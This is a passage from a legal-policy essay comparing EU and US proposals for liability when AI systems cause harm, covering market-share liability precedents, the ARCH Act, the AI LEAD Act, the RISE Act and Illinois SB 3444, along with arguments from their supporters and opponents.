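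Under the directive, a member state may also use a special scheme, preferably one without public money, to compensate victims who can't recover damages because no company is liable or the liable company is insolvent. The directive doesn't say who should pay instead. A country could charge AI developers according to their share of the risk, but it doesn't have to.

### What the American bills leave to judges

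The American bills don't forbid market-share liability. Both model bills preserve victims' existing rights under state law, and the AI LEAD Act overrides state law only where the two conflict. So a California court could still apply *Summers* or *Sindell* to the five developers in situation B, even if California adopted the ARCH Act.

The court might also use those precedents to decide claims under the ARCH Act, because the Act doesn't specify how a victim must prove which model caused the harm. The legislature would have decided that fault doesn't matter, but judges would again face the question that divided them over DES. A federal law that overrode state rules could prevent this, depending on its wording.

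### Supporters and opponents

The Future of Life Institute's main argument for strict liability is that victims "can't prove what they can't see", because a few companies keep their design, training and safety choices private. That is a good reason to stop requiring proof of carelessness, and an equally good reason to relax the requirement to prove whose model did the damage, which the ARCH Act doesn't do.

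In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compares AI to a defective toy car. If the toy breaks and injures a child, the parents can sue its maker. The comparison works for a chatbot that harms a child, since the parents can usually identify the chatbot, but less well for a computer worm of unknown origin. Ohm also favours strict liability for developers, and thinks the common law is flexible enough to deal with AI in the meantime.

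Opponents worry mainly about the cost to American industry. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the wider economy. Several Republicans at the 2026 hearing stressed competition with China. President Trump has urged restraint on regulation. The week of the hearing, AI executives signed voluntary safety commitments that he called "morally binding".

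The AI Frontiers commentary, written before most of these bills, argues more specifically against leaving liability to the states, because judges may lack the technical knowledge to set standards for a technology that is still changing, and because small companies would find it hardest to follow dozens of different state laws. The ARCH Act partly avoids the second problem by covering only companies that train the largest models. None of these opponents objects that a developer would have to pay for a rival's disaster, because none of the bills would require that.

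Other bills would reduce what developers owe. The RISE Act of 2025, whose text Congress.wiki also reproduces, would protect them from some claims over errors that arise when professionals use AI in their work. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, goes further and would shield developers from lawsuits over disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of damage, if the developers had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. OpenAI supports the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

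Under the Illinois bill, a developer whose carelessness killed 100 people might owe their families nothing, even if everyone knew its model caused the deaths. Anyone who objects to *Sindell* because they think damages should repair a proven wrong should also object to this.
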